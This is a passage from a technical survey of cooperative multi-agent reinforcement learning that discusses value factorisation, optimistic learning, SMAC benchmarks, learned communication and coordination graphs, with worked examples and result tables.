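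This may explain why the literature disagrees about hysteretic learning. *SCC-rFMQ* describes it as performing well in stochastic games, while *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reports that hysteretic learners still tend to drift towards inferior policies when random rewards are misleading. Less misleading rewards would draw only the most optimistic learners towards inferior policies.

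Lenient learning makes agents less optimistic over time. *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that agents begin by ignoring low rewards, and become less lenient towards an action each time they try it in the same state. Eventually they learn from average rewards, which corrects the value they assign to the gamble. But in the penalty game, leniency has to last until the teammate picks A more than 37.5% of the time, because before that B has the higher average reward.

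Even ordinary Q-learning somewhat overestimates values when its estimates are noisy, because its target uses the highest estimate at the next step. If nine joint actions are all worth 0 and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages about 1.5. *QSIM* (2026) identifies this maximisation bias as a source of instability in value factorisation. On eight StarCraft maps, its correction gave QMIX higher average win rates and less variation between runs. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) found that optimistic updates can worsen this overestimation in deep Q-learning, and so fail to improve the underlying method.

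### How far Weighted QMIX shares the problem

Weighted QMIX's optimistic weighting also gives some errors less weight than others, but its training data include the whole joint action, so it does not need to infer whether a teammate explored. In the theoretical analysis, the weights depend on expected values, so chance does not affect them.

The practical algorithm replaces the expected value with a single sampled target, $y = r + \gamma\hat{Q}^*(s',\bar{\mathbf{a}}')$. As Rashid and colleagues specify it, a sample gets weight 1 if $Q_{tot} < y$ and weight $\alpha$ otherwise. (This $\alpha$ is a weight, not a learning rate.) Lucky outcomes of the same joint action therefore count more than unlucky ones. For the gamble, $Q_{tot}$ settles at

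$$\frac{4}{0.4 + 0.6\,\alpha}$$

which is the hysteretic formula with $\alpha$ in place of $\beta/\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ the gamble looks worth 8.7, and the team takes it instead of the sure 5. With $\alpha = 0.75$ it looks worth 4.7, and the team chooses correctly.

The error does not spread to earlier steps, though, because their targets use the separate estimate $\hat{Q}^*$. This estimate is trained on the same targets without weights, so its value for the gamble is correct, at 4. The agents still take the gamble because they choose actions using their utilities, not $\hat{Q}^*$.

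Central weighting instead gives full weight to every sample of the team's current choice, and to any other sample whose target exceeds the estimated value of that choice. While the team takes the sure payoff, the gamble's wins get full weight but its losses don't, so with $\alpha$ below 2/3 the gamble's estimated value rises above 5 and the team switches to it. Once the gamble is the current choice, its losses also get full weight, and its estimated value falls back towards 4. The team then returns to the sure payoff, and the cycle repeats.

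Comparing $Q_{tot}$ with $\hat{Q}^*(s,\mathbf{a})$ instead of $y$ would bring optimistic weighting closer to the theory, because the weight would no longer depend on whether a particular sample was lucky. The weighting would still rely on $\hat{Q}^*$ being accurate.

*Toward Risk-based Optimistic Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes DRIMA, a method with separate risk settings for teammates' actions and for randomness in the environment. In principle, this lets agents be optimistic about their teammates without also being optimistic about chance outcomes.

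### StarCraft without looking

Much of the evidence for value factorisation comes from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of 14 combat maps. In *SMACv2* (2023), Ellis, Cook and colleagues asked how much the agents need to observe on these maps. If a task always starts in the same state and its transitions are deterministic, the team can find the best sequence of joint actions during training and replay it. Each agent then needs only the time step and its own identity, so the decentralised optimum equals the shared-information optimum, however little the agents see.

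Ellis and colleagues trained "open-loop" versions of QMIX and MAPPO, whose agents received the time step and their identity but no observations of allies or enemies. The centralised part of training still used the true state. On four maps, bane_vs_bane, 3s5z, 1c3s5z and 2s3z, open-loop MAPPO did as well as MAPPO with full observations. On others, such as 8m_vs_9m and 27m_vs_30m, it did clearly worse but still won often. Open-loop MAPPO learned nothing on 2c_vs_64zg, but open-loop QMIX did well there. The open-loop approach failed completely on only four maps: 3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor, 6h_vs_8z and 5m_vs_6m.

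These open-loop agents had some information about enemy positions. According to the appendix, they also received the game's list of available actions, which includes an attack on an enemy only if that enemy is within range. Some of their success may depend on this information.

In another test, Ellis and colleagues hid every feature of the state and observations and trained a new network to predict a trained QMIX team's joint values. On corridor, its typical error was 7.8% of the average value, compared with 3.7% when it saw everything. The figures were 8.7% and 4.1% on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, and 21% and 14% on 5m_vs_6m. This is weaker evidence that agents can do without observations, because open-loop policies failed on all three maps. A network can predict roughly how well a battle is going from the time alone and still miss the small differences in value that determine which action is best.

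High win rates on many of the original maps are therefore poor evidence that factorisation copes with partial observability. QMIX succeeded on 8m even with its agents' sight range set to zero. The maps still test whether a team can discover a difficult sequence of actions, but many of them hardly test whether the team can respond to something that only one agent has seen.

Ellis and colleagues call partial observability meaningful if one agent sees something that matters for another's actions and that the other cannot infer. Sensor and Hallway both meet this definition. In Hallway, each agent's position matters to its teammate. Yet agents following a timetable win every game of the original Hallway, so meaningful partial observability does not always lower the best achievable win rate.

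### SMACv2

SMACv2 randomises each team's unit types and starting positions in every episode, and replaces the fixed sight and attack ranges with each unit's true ones, subject to a minimum attack range. It has 15 standard scenarios, five for each of StarCraft's three races. The open-loop method, based on MAPPO, could not learn a good policy on any of them. QMIX generally did better than MAPPO, though their final results were mostly similar, and QPLEX did worse than QMIX on several scenarios. All of these methods won few games when outnumbered, especially with 20 units against 23.

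More recent results show that these tasks remain much harder than the original ones. *MAGIC* (2026) reports these win rates over five runs:

| Method | 3s5z (original) | Protoss, 5 against 5 (SMACv2) |
|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 92.4% | 36.8% |
| MAPPO | 94.1% | 47.5% |
| MAGIC | 97.8% | 66.5% |

Here MAPPO is ahead of QMIX, so their order seems to depend on the implementation and tuning.

These scores don't show how well the best possible team could do without messages. Random armies and positions can make some battles unwinnable, just as failed moves make some Hallway episodes unwinnable, and can also leave individual agents without useful information.

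Ellis and colleagues built an extension to hide such facts. Only the first agent to spot an enemy is sure to see it. When that enemy comes within range of a teammate, the teammate can see it with probability $p$, and otherwise never sees it during that episode. The extension also removes the list of available actions, which would reveal enemy positions. With six agents against five enemies, QMIX and MAPPO came close to solving some scenarios at $p = 1$, but struggled at $p = 0$ and did about as poorly at $p = 0.5$. Ellis and colleagues suggest that agents could communicate implicitly through their behaviour in this setting. Some of the drop may be unavoidable, because hiding enemies can also lower the decentralised optimum.

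### Learning the spread of returns

A standard factorised method learns only average returns, so it cannot distinguish a guaranteed return of 5 from a gamble that averages 5. *DFAC Framework* (Sun, Lee and Lee, 2021) replaces each utility $Q_i$ with a random variable $Z_i$ that represents a distribution of returns. Its condition, distributional IGM, requires the agents' actions with the highest average $Z_i$ to form the joint action with the highest average $Z_{tot}$. *A Unified Framework for Factorizing Distributional Value Functions for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that this is ordinary IGM applied to the averages.

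Monotonicity no longer guarantees IGM if the mixer acts on random utilities. The 2023 paper gives an example with one agent, which chooses between a sure payoff of 2 and a gamble with an even chance of 0 or 3, worth 1.5 on average. A monotonic mixer that applies the exponential function turns the sure payoff into $e^2 \approx 7.4$ and the gamble into an average of $(e^0 + e^3)/2 \approx 10.5$, so the gamble ranks higher after mixing.

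DFAC avoids this by mixing only the averages and adding the spread separately. For QMIX, with $Q_i = \mathbb{E}[Z_i]$, this gives

$$Z_{tot} = f_s(Q_1,\dots,Q_n) + \sum_i (Z_i - Q_i)$$

The second term has an average of zero, so it cannot change which joint action looks best. Each agent's network learns quantiles of its distribution, such as the value that exceeds the return 90% of the time. To fit that quantile, training gives underestimates nine times the weight of overestimates. An agent that used only this quantile would be as optimistic as a hysteretic learner, but the agents choose actions by the average over all quantiles, which recovers the expected return.

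DFAC combines the agents' return distributions with little computation by adding their matching quantiles, as if all the agents' returns were high or low together. In a noisy version of the two-step game from the QMIX paper, the best final payoff has a mean of 8 and a variance of 29. DMIX, the DFAC version of QMIX, learned a mean of 8.14 and a variance of 25.3, and found the optimal policy.

Modelling the spread of returns does not correct a mixer that estimates their averages wrongly. In a noisy matrix game from the 2023 paper, QMIX and its distributional version, DMIX, both scored 6, while QPLEX and its distributional version both scored 8.

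Sun and colleagues report large gains on SMAC's five hardest maps. The table gives median win rates over five runs of 8 million steps. DDN is the DFAC version of VDN.

| Map | VDN | DDN | QMIX | DMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6h_vs_8z | 0% | 84% | 13% | 49% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 89% | 94% | 67% | 91% |
| MMM2 | 89% | 97% | 92% | 95% |
| 27m_vs_30m | 63% | 91% | 85% | 85% |
| corridor | 85% | 95% | 38% | 90% |

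DFAC improved QMIX most on the three of these maps where open-loop policies failed. This may be because DFAC helps agents deal with randomness, or because QMIX had the most room to improve there. Sun and colleagues attribute the gains to distributional learning in general, which can help a network learn better internal representations even if agents don't use the spread of the distribution to choose actions. Independent Q-learning also improved on four of the five maps when it learned distributions, so much of the benefit may have little to do with factorisation.

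### Preparing for a different environment

DFAC learns how returns vary in the training environment. Qu, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization*, address a team whose environment changes after training. They consider a set $\mathcal{P}$ of possible environments around the one used for training, and value each joint action by its worst case:

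$$Q^{\mathcal{P}}_{tot}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) = \inf_{P\in\mathcal{P}} Q^{P}_{tot}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})$$

Their condition, distributionally robust IGM, requires the agents' separate choices to maximise this worst-case value. The condition can fail if each agent prepares for its own worst case, because those worst cases may be different environments. Qu and colleagues instead take every agent's utilities from the same environment, the one that is worst for the team's best robust joint action.

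The result holds if that definition also requires the shared environment to be the worst for every joint action at once. Without this restriction, suppose a safe joint action is worth 5 in every environment, while a risky one is worth 6 in the training environment and 3 in the worst. The training environment then counts as a worst case for the safe action, but utilities taken from it favour the risky one, even though its worst case is lower. An environment that is worst for every joint action exists when the worst case is attained, because the set of environments lets the transitions after each joint history and joint action vary separately.

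The theorem also assumes that the joint observations reveal the state, and that some utilities satisfy IGM in every environment in the set. Sensor meets the first assumption but not the second, so the theorem does not solve the problem of missing information.

Qu and colleagues test two kinds of set. In the simpler one, the next step can go arbitrarily wrong with probability $\rho$. If the worst outcome is a failure state worth nothing, the training target becomes

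$$y = r + \gamma(1-\rho)\,Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}',\bar{\mathbf{a}}')$$

This is the ordinary target with a smaller discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the agents train as if $\gamma$ were 0.891. In Hallway this would make waiting less attractive, even when delayed moves make waiting more useful. The other set contains every environment whose transition probabilities are within a total variation distance of $\rho$ from the original. Its target depends on how the next values are spread, so it does more than shorten the agents' horizon.

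The main tests involved heating and cooling a building, with agents trained in one climate and season and tested in another. The table gives normalised returns when both changed:

| Method | VDN | QMIX | QTRAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.440 | 0.478 | 0.654 |
| Robust, arbitrary failures | 0.551 | 0.500 | 0.682 |
| Robust, total variation | 0.627 | 0.520 | 0.733 |

VDN's gain is clear, but QMIX's gain is smaller than the standard error on each average, which is about 0.05. When only the season changed, the total-variation version raised QMIX's return from 0.895 to 0.916.

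Qu and colleagues also trained VDN and QMIX on the StarCraft map 3s_vs_5z and added noise to the observed enemy positions at test time. Robust training with a small $\rho$ raised the win rate significantly, while a large $\rho$ lowered it by making the agents too cautious. As with the noisy observations in MessySMAC, a change in training recovered some of the lost performance without giving the agents extra information during play.

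## Messages and pairwise value terms during execution

Under full decomposition, each agent acts on its own history alone, so no mixer or training method can take a team past the decentralised optimum. Two groups of methods give up full decomposition. The first feeds teammates' messages into the agents' utilities. The second adds value terms that depend on pairs of agents, and the agents must exchange information to find the joint action that maximises these terms. Either change raises the limit on a team's return, up to the shared-information optimum if the agents can exchange enough. When such a method beats QMIX, the gain may come from the extra information, from easier learning, or from both.

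### How NDQ learns what to send

In NDQ (nearly decomposable Q-functions), Wang and colleagues kept QMIX's mixer and added messages to the input of the utilities. Agent $j$ scores its actions with $Q_j(h_j,a_j,m_j^{in})$, where $m_j^{in}$ collects the messages it has just received.

To write a message, an encoder network takes the sender's history and the receiver's identity and outputs a short list of numbers. The message is that list plus Gaussian noise with a variance of 1 in each component:

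$$m_{ij} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(f_m(h_i,j),\, I\big)$$

Because of the noise, a component gives the receiver useful information only if its mean is well away from zero. The signal in Hallway had a mean of 5.24, and a receiver that counted anything above 2.62 as a signal would miss it about 0.4% of the time.

Two extra terms shape the messages. The first raises the mutual information between message $m_{ij}$ and the receiver's action $a_j$, given what agent $j$ knows from its own history and its other messages. This quantity cannot be computed directly, so NDQ trains a small network $q_\xi$ to predict the receiver's action from the receiver's history and incoming messages. Reducing the network's prediction error, measured by cross-entropy (CE), raises a lower bound on the mutual information.

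With only this term, the encoder could give every history its own region of message space, and no message would look droppable. The second term therefore makes messages small. Wang and colleagues wanted to minimise the entropy of the messages, but an encoder that controlled its own noise could do so by shrinking the variance to zero. That is why they fix the variance at 1. They then penalise the divergence of each message's distribution from pure noise centred on zero, which works out as half the squared length of the mean. For one sender and one receiver, the whole loss is

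$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{TD} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(p(a_j\mid\mathbf{h}),\,q_\xi(a_j\mid h_j,m_j^{in})\big) + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\|f_m(h_i,j)\|^2\Big]$$

The temporal-difference error $\mathcal{L}_{TD}$ also trains the encoder, through the receiver's utility. This partly addresses an objection from Zuo and colleagues, who point out that a misleading message can have high mutual information with the receiver's action and still lower the reward.

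After training, the agents can drop message components whose means fall below a threshold, which was 2 in Sensor and 3 in Hallway. The receiver fills each gap with a zero, using a short binary mask that marks the missing components. If every component falls below the threshold, the agent sends nothing.

### NDQ on StarCraft

Wang and colleagues cut the agents' sight range from 9 to 2 and trained on six maps for 20 million steps, with five runs per method. Messages had three components, with $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\beta = 10^{-5}$. (In Sensor, that value of $\beta$ had left a redundant message in place.) NDQ beat QMIX, and also beat a version of QMIX with TarMAC, an earlier method in which receivers use attention to weight incoming messages. The advantage over QMIX was clearest on three maps:

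- On 1o2r_vs_4r, an Overseer has found four enemy Reapers, and two Roaches that start elsewhere have to reach them.
- On 1o10b_vs_1r, an Overseer has found one enemy Roach on a map full of cliffs, and ten Banelings have to reach it.
- On 3b_vs_1h1m, three Banelings have to blow up a Hydralisk together, before an enemy Medivac can heal it.

The Overseer maps resemble Sensor because one agent knows something the others need and cannot infer. The third map is closer to Hallway because the difficulty is getting the agents to act at the same moment.

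Dropping 80% of the messages at test time had little effect on NDQ's win rates, but dropping the 80% with the lowest weights in QMIX with TarMAC lowered its win rates significantly. When Wang and colleagues dropped all of NDQ's messages, its win rates fell dramatically. In a control task where two agents search separate rooms for landmarks and do not need to communicate, NDQ scored 96.0 both with all its messages and with none, the same as QMIX.

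### Why a signal makes Hallway easier to learn

In Hallway, each NDQ agent signals from the last cell of its corridor, and both enter the goal once both have signalled. A signal in one direction would not be enough, because if only B signalled, B would not know when A had arrived. With two signals, both agents learn in the same step that they can go.

The signal also corrects the averages that lead early learners to go too soon. The table gives A's expected reward in the earlier case, where A stands on its last cell while B still moves at random from one of its four cells.

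| What A knows about B | A goes at once | A waits one step, then goes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| B is on its last cell | 3.33 | 1.10 |
| B is not on its last cell | 0 | 0.37 |

Without a message, A learns to go immediately, but with one it learns to go if B is ready and wait otherwise, even though B has not learned anything yet. The agents therefore don't have to discover a shared timetable before waiting is worthwhile.

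### Broadcasting everything

NDQ's agents have to learn a message code before they can use it. In MASIA, Guan and colleagues avoid this by having every agent broadcast its observation at every step. Each agent runs the same attention-based encoder over all the observations to produce one summary of the team's situation. A second network then weights each part of the summary between 0 and 1, based on the agent's own observation, and the weighted summary becomes an input to the agent's utility function.

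The encoder is trained on the reward and two additional losses. One penalises a decoder's errors in reconstructing the true state from the summary, and the other penalises a model's errors in predicting the summary up to two steps ahead. The true state is needed only in training.

MASIA learned Hallway with corridors of 4, 6 and 10 cells, and also the five-agent version with two groups. FullComm, a simpler variant in which agents use one another's raw observations, learned both too. NDQ and TarMAC did poorly or failed, although NDQ had won every game of the original two-agent version. Without MASIA's two extra losses, some runs on the grouped version failed within 2 million steps.

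Sun and colleagues got similar results from M2I2, whose agents send only the 60% of their observations that another network ranks as most important. They report each method's gain over its message-free counterpart divided by the share of communication it uses. For the version with four agents, multiplying by that share gives gains of about 99 percentage points for M2I2 and MASIA, 50 for TarMAC, and none for the other two methods, MAIC and SMS.

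More information can also make a task harder to learn. In Traffic Junction, where cars have to cross intersections without colliding, Guan and colleagues found that QMIX learned better when each car could see one cell around it than when it saw only its own cell or the whole map. They also trained teams on stored episodes from experts on the medium-sized map. A method without messages succeeded 87.9% of the time. Adding FullComm lowered this to 15.8%, while adding MASIA gave 88.6%. Extra observations cannot lower the best possible return, because agents can ignore them, so FullComm's poor result is a failure of learning.

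### Taking messages away again

MUTE (Zuo et al., 2026) starts from a MASIA team with unlimited communication and removes most of its messages. Training takes 2 million steps with full communication, then half a million to estimate each message's value, and finally 1.5 million to remove the low-value messages.

The value of agent $i$'s message is the drop in the joint value if nobody receives it:

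$$\Delta Q_i = Q^*_{tot}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) - Q^*_{tot}(\mathbf{h},\tilde{\mathbf{a}})$$

In $\tilde{\mathbf{a}}$, the sender keeps its action and its teammates choose again without the message. Suppose the Hallway agents are all on their last cells and one broadcasts that it is about to move to the goal. Without the message, the sender would move alone and the team would lose, so the message is worth the whole reward. If an agent sends a message halfway down its corridor while the others are still walking, the message changes nobody's action and is worth nothing.

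Recomputing everyone's choices for each message is slow, so a network learns to estimate all the values at once. A message counts as low-value if its estimate falls below a running average. The last stage then minimises

$$\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{low-value}} \|m_i\|_1 \;+\; \beta \sum_i \big(Q_i^* - Q_i\big)^2$$

The first sum pushes low-value messages towards exactly zero. The second, with $\beta = 10$, keeps each agent's utilities close to a frozen copy from the fully communicating team. This second sum also helps when two agents report the same fact, and each message seems worthless as long as the other exists. Zuo and colleagues argue that losing both would change the utilities, so training should keep one.

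Both parts of the method contributed to its win rate. On the StarCraft map MMM2, the win rate fell from about 95% to below 30% without the second sum. On 1o10b_vs_1r, removing messages at random instead of by value gave a win rate of about 50%, compared with about 80% for the full method. On the same map, MUTE won 77% of games when message removal began after 2 million steps of ordinary training, but only 25% when it began after half a million.

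Zuo and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the return a team can lose, but it is too loose to guarantee anything in Hallway. One of its terms is $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest error in the joint value. They measured an error of 0.15 in Hallway, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ this term alone is 30, three times the reward for winning the original game.

The experiments are more convincing because MUTE still won every game in both four-agent and grouped Hallway after losing at least 90% of its messages. Agents penalised for communicating during ordinary training also won every game in the four-agent version, but they still used 43% to 56% of their messages.

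### What happens without the last few messages

Zuo and colleagues then dropped messages at rates from 10% to 100% and scored each method by the area under its win-rate curve. A team that always won would score close to 1. In Hallway, MUTE scored 0.554 and the next best method, MAIC, scored 0.178. In the grouped version, MUTE scored 0.157 and the next best, MASIA, scored 0.018.

These areas put an upper limit on the win rate of MUTE's team with no messages. If the win rate only falls as more messages are lost, the rate at 100% dropout cannot exceed the average over the whole range, which is about 62% in Hallway and 17% in the grouped version. Losing the last few messages therefore lowered the team's win rate by at least 38 percentage points in Hallway and 83 in the grouped version.

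One broadcast per game could be both sufficient and indispensable under a simple rule. The agents in the corridors of 4, 6 and 8 cells walk to their last cells and wait. The agent in the ten-cell corridor also walks to its last cell, and once it is there and seven steps have passed, it broadcasts and all four go. They win every game. A game lasts 8.3 steps on average, so the agents could send about 33 broadcasts, and one is 3% of that, the same rate as in Zuo and colleagues' tables. If the broadcast is lost, the sender goes alone and the team loses. The win rate would therefore fall in a straight line from 100% to zero as dropout rises, and the area under the line would be 0.5. A rule of this kind would fit MUTE's results, though its agents may have learned something else.

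### Does the task need messages, or does the learner?

Dropping messages after training measures how much a particular policy relies on them, not whether the task requires them. Wang and colleagues took NDQ's collapse without messages as proof that its advantage came from communicating, which is a fair conclusion about the team they had trained. But in Hallway, a team following a timetable would win every game without messages, while the NDQ team with its messages cut would wait on the last cells until time ran out and lose every game.

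Retraining the agents as the messages disappear is a better test, and Zuo and colleagues ran one when they doubled MUTE's threshold for keeping a message. On three StarCraft maps the agents ended up sending nothing at all:

| Map | Win rate and messages sent, normal threshold | Win rate and messages sent, doubled threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Zerg, 10 against 10 | 55%, 3% | 54%, 0% |
| Terran, 10 against 10 | 57%, 5% | 48%, 0% |
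| 1o10b_vs_1r | 74%, 8% | 39%, 0% |

On the Zerg map, the agents could do without messages by the end of training. On 1o10b_vs_1r, the team lost nearly half its wins without them, which would fit the Banelings having to search for an enemy that only the Overseer could see. The remaining 39% win rate comes from one method, and a better learner might win more without messages. In Hallway, doubling the threshold backfired. The agents sent more messages (16% instead of 3%) and won only 55% of games, with very large differences between runs.

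The normal communication rates show a similar pattern. If only the Overseer sent messages, and did so at every step, the rate would be 9% on 1o10b_vs_1r and 33% on 1o2r_vs_4r. MUTE settled at 8% and 23%. On MMM2 and corridor, which have no such scout, it settled at 2% and 1%.

None of these tests can prove that a task needs messages, because a message-free learner may have failed to find a good policy that exists. Proving this requires calculating the decentralised optimum, which is possible for Sensor and Hallway but not, so far, for StarCraft. It is easier to show that a task does not need messages, since one message-free team that does well is enough.

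### Value terms for pairs of agents

The other way to give up full decomposition is to change the value function itself. A coordination graph has one node per agent and an edge between agents whose actions affect each other's results. Deep coordination graphs (DCG), which Böhmer and colleagues introduced in 2020, use neural networks for the values and connect every pair of agents by default:

$$Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} q_i(h_i,a_i) + \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{\{i,j\}\in E} q_{ij}(h_i,h_j,a_i,a_j)$$

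Here $E$ is the set of edges. The first sum is the same as VDN's, up to a constant. The second adds a payoff table for each pair of agents, and each table depends on both agents' histories.

With two agents, the pair term can represent any payoffs. In the penalty game, which pays 8 if both agents pick A, −12 if only one does and 0 otherwise, let $q_1 = q_2 = 0$ and let $q_{12}$ be the payoff table. Agent 1 can judge each action by the best reply to it. A is worth 8 and B and C are worth 0, so it picks A. Agent 2 does the same. VDN ranks A last because it averages over the teammate's actions. An optimistic learner would also pick A, but it would overvalue actions with random rewards because it gives more weight to lucky outcomes. The pair term avoids this because each entry in the table is the average reward for one joint action.

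Pairs are not always enough for larger teams. Take the earlier game in which three agents each join in or stay out. With all joint actions equally common, the closest fit from pair terms is:

| Agents joining in | True payoff | Best fit with pair terms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 4.4 |
| 2 | −12 | −6.4 |
| 1 | 0 | −5.6 |
| 0 | 1 | 6.6 |

The fit ranks "nobody joins" first, so the team earns 1 instead of 10.

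Pair terms work better in Hallway. Suppose three agents stand on their last cells. If all go, they earn 10; if all wait, they can still earn 9.9 after discounting; and any mismatch loses the game. The same calculation gives 9.99 for all going, 9.91 for all waiting and almost exactly 0 for the rest. The fit is close because a group agrees exactly when every pair in it agrees. With four agents the fit is looser, but going together still gets the highest value.

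### Choosing a joint action is communication

QMIX's agents can each maximise their own utility. With pair terms, an agent's best action depends on its teammates' choices, so the agents have to work out the joint action together. The usual procedure is Max-Sum, in which neighbours exchange messages for several rounds. In a simplified form, agent $j$ tells agent $i$, for each action $a_i$, the best total that it and the agents beyond it could achieve:

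$$\mu_{j\to i}(a_i) = \max_{a_j}\Big[q_{ij}(a_i,a_j) + q_j(a_j) + \sum_{k\ne i}\mu_{k\to j}(a_j)\Big]$$

The sum covers agent $j$'s other neighbours. After the last round, each agent adds its own $q_i$ to the incoming messages and takes the action with the highest total.

In Sensor, where sensor 1 cannot see target 2, a chain from sensor 1 to 2 to 3 would solve the problem. Let each scan cost 5 through $q_i$, and let the pair terms hold the rewards of 20 and 30 for locating the targets. When target 2 is present:

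1. Sensor 3 tells sensor 2 that scanning area 2 would bring in $30 - 5 = 25$, and anything else 0.
2. Sensor 2 can therefore earn $25 - 5 = 20$ by turning to area 2. It tells sensor 1 that the others can get 20 whether sensor 1 scans or not.
3. For sensor 1, scanning is worth $20 - 5 = 15$ and staying off is worth 20, so it stays off.

When target 2 is absent, sensor 2's message is 15 if sensor 1 scans and 0 if sensor 1 stays off, so sensor 1 scans for a net 10. The team averages 15 per step, the best possible with shared information. Sensor 1 never receives target 2's status directly, but sensor 2's message contains all the information it needs to choose its action.

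Communication grows quickly with team size. Twelve fully connected agents have 66 edges. *Deep Meta Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Hare and colleagues, 2026) takes eight rounds of messages as its starting point. With that setting, the twelve agents exchange 1,056 messages before every action. They must also share their histories, or summaries of them, because each pair term takes those of both agents as input. DCG results are therefore little evidence of what agents could do on their own.

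### Fewer edges

CASEC, the method in *Context-Aware Sparse Coordination Graphs*, keeps only the edges that seem to matter at the current step. It scores an edge by how much one agent's payoff varies with the other's action:

$$\zeta_{ij} = \max_{a_i}\,\mathrm{Var}_{a_j}\big[q_{ij}(h_i,h_j,a_i,a_j)\big]$$

When two Hallway agents are both on their last cells, an agent that goes gets 10 if its teammate also goes and 0 if the teammate stays or turns back, so its payoff has a variance of about 22 across the teammate's actions. If one of them is still far away, its next move doesn't affect the other's immediate payoff from going, and the edge between them scores close to zero. CASEC keeps a fixed share of the highest-scoring edges and adds a loss that discourages variance the payoffs don't require. Wang and colleagues prove that removing a low-variance edge is less likely to change the agents'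 choices.

On the twelve-agent grouped Hallway task, CASEC removed half the edges, which the paper reports as a 50% saving in communication. The saving applies to the rounds of Max-Sum, but scoring an edge still requires knowing both agents' histories. CASEC beat VDN, QMIX and Weighted QMIX on this task but lost to DCG, which keeps all the edges. The paper states that fully decomposed methods cannot solve Hallway when the starting positions are random, but the timetable is a counterexample as long as agents know their group.

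Max-Sum guarantees the best joint action only if the graph has no cycles, and CASEC's graphs can have them. SOP-CG, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses only graphs for which the agents can find the exact maximum quickly, such as trees or separate pairs. It learns which graph to use by treating that choice as the action of an extra, imaginary agent. A tree would suit Hallway, because if every agent in a tree agrees with its neighbours, all the agents agree.

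### Deep meta coordination graphs

Deep meta coordination graphs (DMCG), introduced in 2025, keep DCG's pair terms on all edges but change their inputs. Before computing any values, DMCG passes every agent's observation through a graph network, so each agent's input includes information from its teammates. It builds the graphs for this network by multiplying together weighted mixtures of several base graphs. The products can represent chains of influence from one agent through another to a third.

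However, all the base graphs start as the same complete graph, and the paper describes learning only the mixture weights. A weighted average of identical graphs is the same graph, so unless training also changes the base graphs, the method reduces to combining each agent's observation with the team's average before applying DCG.

Gupta and colleagues tested it with four runs per method on tasks from the CASEC paper. In Pursuit, two predators must catch a prey together, and a lone attempt reduces the reward by 1.

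| Method | Win rate in grouped Hallway | Training time for Hallway | Score in Pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMCG | 99% | 30 hours | 4.6 |
| DCG | 98% | 14 hours | 4.4 |
| DICG | 82% | 3 hours | 0.0 |
| NLCG | 65% | 5 hours | 3 |
| CASEC | 5% | 5 hours | 3.5 |

VDN and QMIX learned no useful policy on either task. In Hallway, DMCG beats plain DCG by one percentage point but takes about twice as long to train. DMCG also scales poorly because the numbers of base graphs, mixtures and layers all equal the number of agents $n$ in these tests. The computation needed to build the graphs therefore grows as $n^5$, so doubling the team multiplies it by 32.

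CASEC's 5% may be partly due to its settings. Gupta and colleagues used a threshold of 0.3. If this means they kept 30% of the edges, their graphs were sparser than those Wang and colleagues chose for Hallway.

DICG is the most informative comparison because its agents pool their observations through attention, but it has no pair terms and learns the values with QMIX. It won 82% of Hallway games but scored nothing in Pursuit, where DCG did well. Pooling information seems to be most of what a learner needs in Hallway. In Pursuit, where agents are penalised for attempting a capture alone, pooling information was not enough, and only the methods with pair terms learned to hunt.

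Neither advantage carried over to SMACv2, the randomised StarCraft benchmark. With five Protoss units on each side, DMCG and DCG did about equally well, and QMIX, which uses no communication, beat both. Gupta and colleagues suggest that agents in these battles rarely incur a penalty for acting alone.

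## Sharing information in training only

Agents learn Hallway more easily when they share what they see, but they can win every game without sharing by following a timetable. Teacher-student methods try to get the benefit of sharing without needing it during play. A teacher team with extra information learns the task, and student agents that see only local histories learn to copy its choices. Only the students act after training, so their return still cannot exceed the decentralised optimum. Chen (2019), in *A New Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed an early version in which agents first train policies with a shared global component and then derive local policies from them.

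### Errors that accumulate

Hong and colleagues based their method on an argument about errors in QMIX's values. The decomposition is lossy wherever local histories leave out something that matters. Each training target also includes the estimated value of the next step, which carries its own error, and so on to the end of the episode. If $e_{dec}(k)$ is the decomposition error at step $k$ and $e_{other}(k)$ covers all other errors, the total is

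$$\mathrm{Error}(t) = \sum_{k=t}^{\text{end}} \gamma^{\,k-t}\big[e_{dec}(k) + e_{other}(k)\big]$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a decomposition error of 1 at each of 100 steps adds up to about 63.

The remedy, IGM-DA, gives the teacher's agents the full state and trains them with an ordinary mixer. The students learn from the teacher by supervised learning, separately from the value updates, so the decomposition error enters the formula once, as $e_{dec}(t)$, instead of at every step.

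But the formula concerns errors in a value estimate, and the students still act on incomplete information at every step. In the Sensor task, sensor 1 cannot see target 2. If that target appears 60% of the time, the teacher switches sensor 1 off in 60% of steps, so a student that copies its most frequent choice keeps sensor 1 off permanently. Sensor 2 sees both areas and copies its teacher exactly, so it scans area 1 in vain whenever target 2 is absent. The team earns $0.6 \times 20 - 0.4 \times 5 = 10$ per step, while the teacher earns 16 and the best team without messages earns 13. The students therefore earn 3 less per step than they could with the information they have, and this loss does accumulate.

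On StarCraft maps with the agents' sight range set to zero, IGM-DA improved QMIX's win rate on all six maps:

| Map | QMIX | QMIX with IGM-DA |
|---|---|---|
| 3s5z | 90.2% | 93.3% |
| 5m_vs_6m | 36.4% | 50.6% |
| MMM2 | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| 8m | 98.3% | 99.2% |
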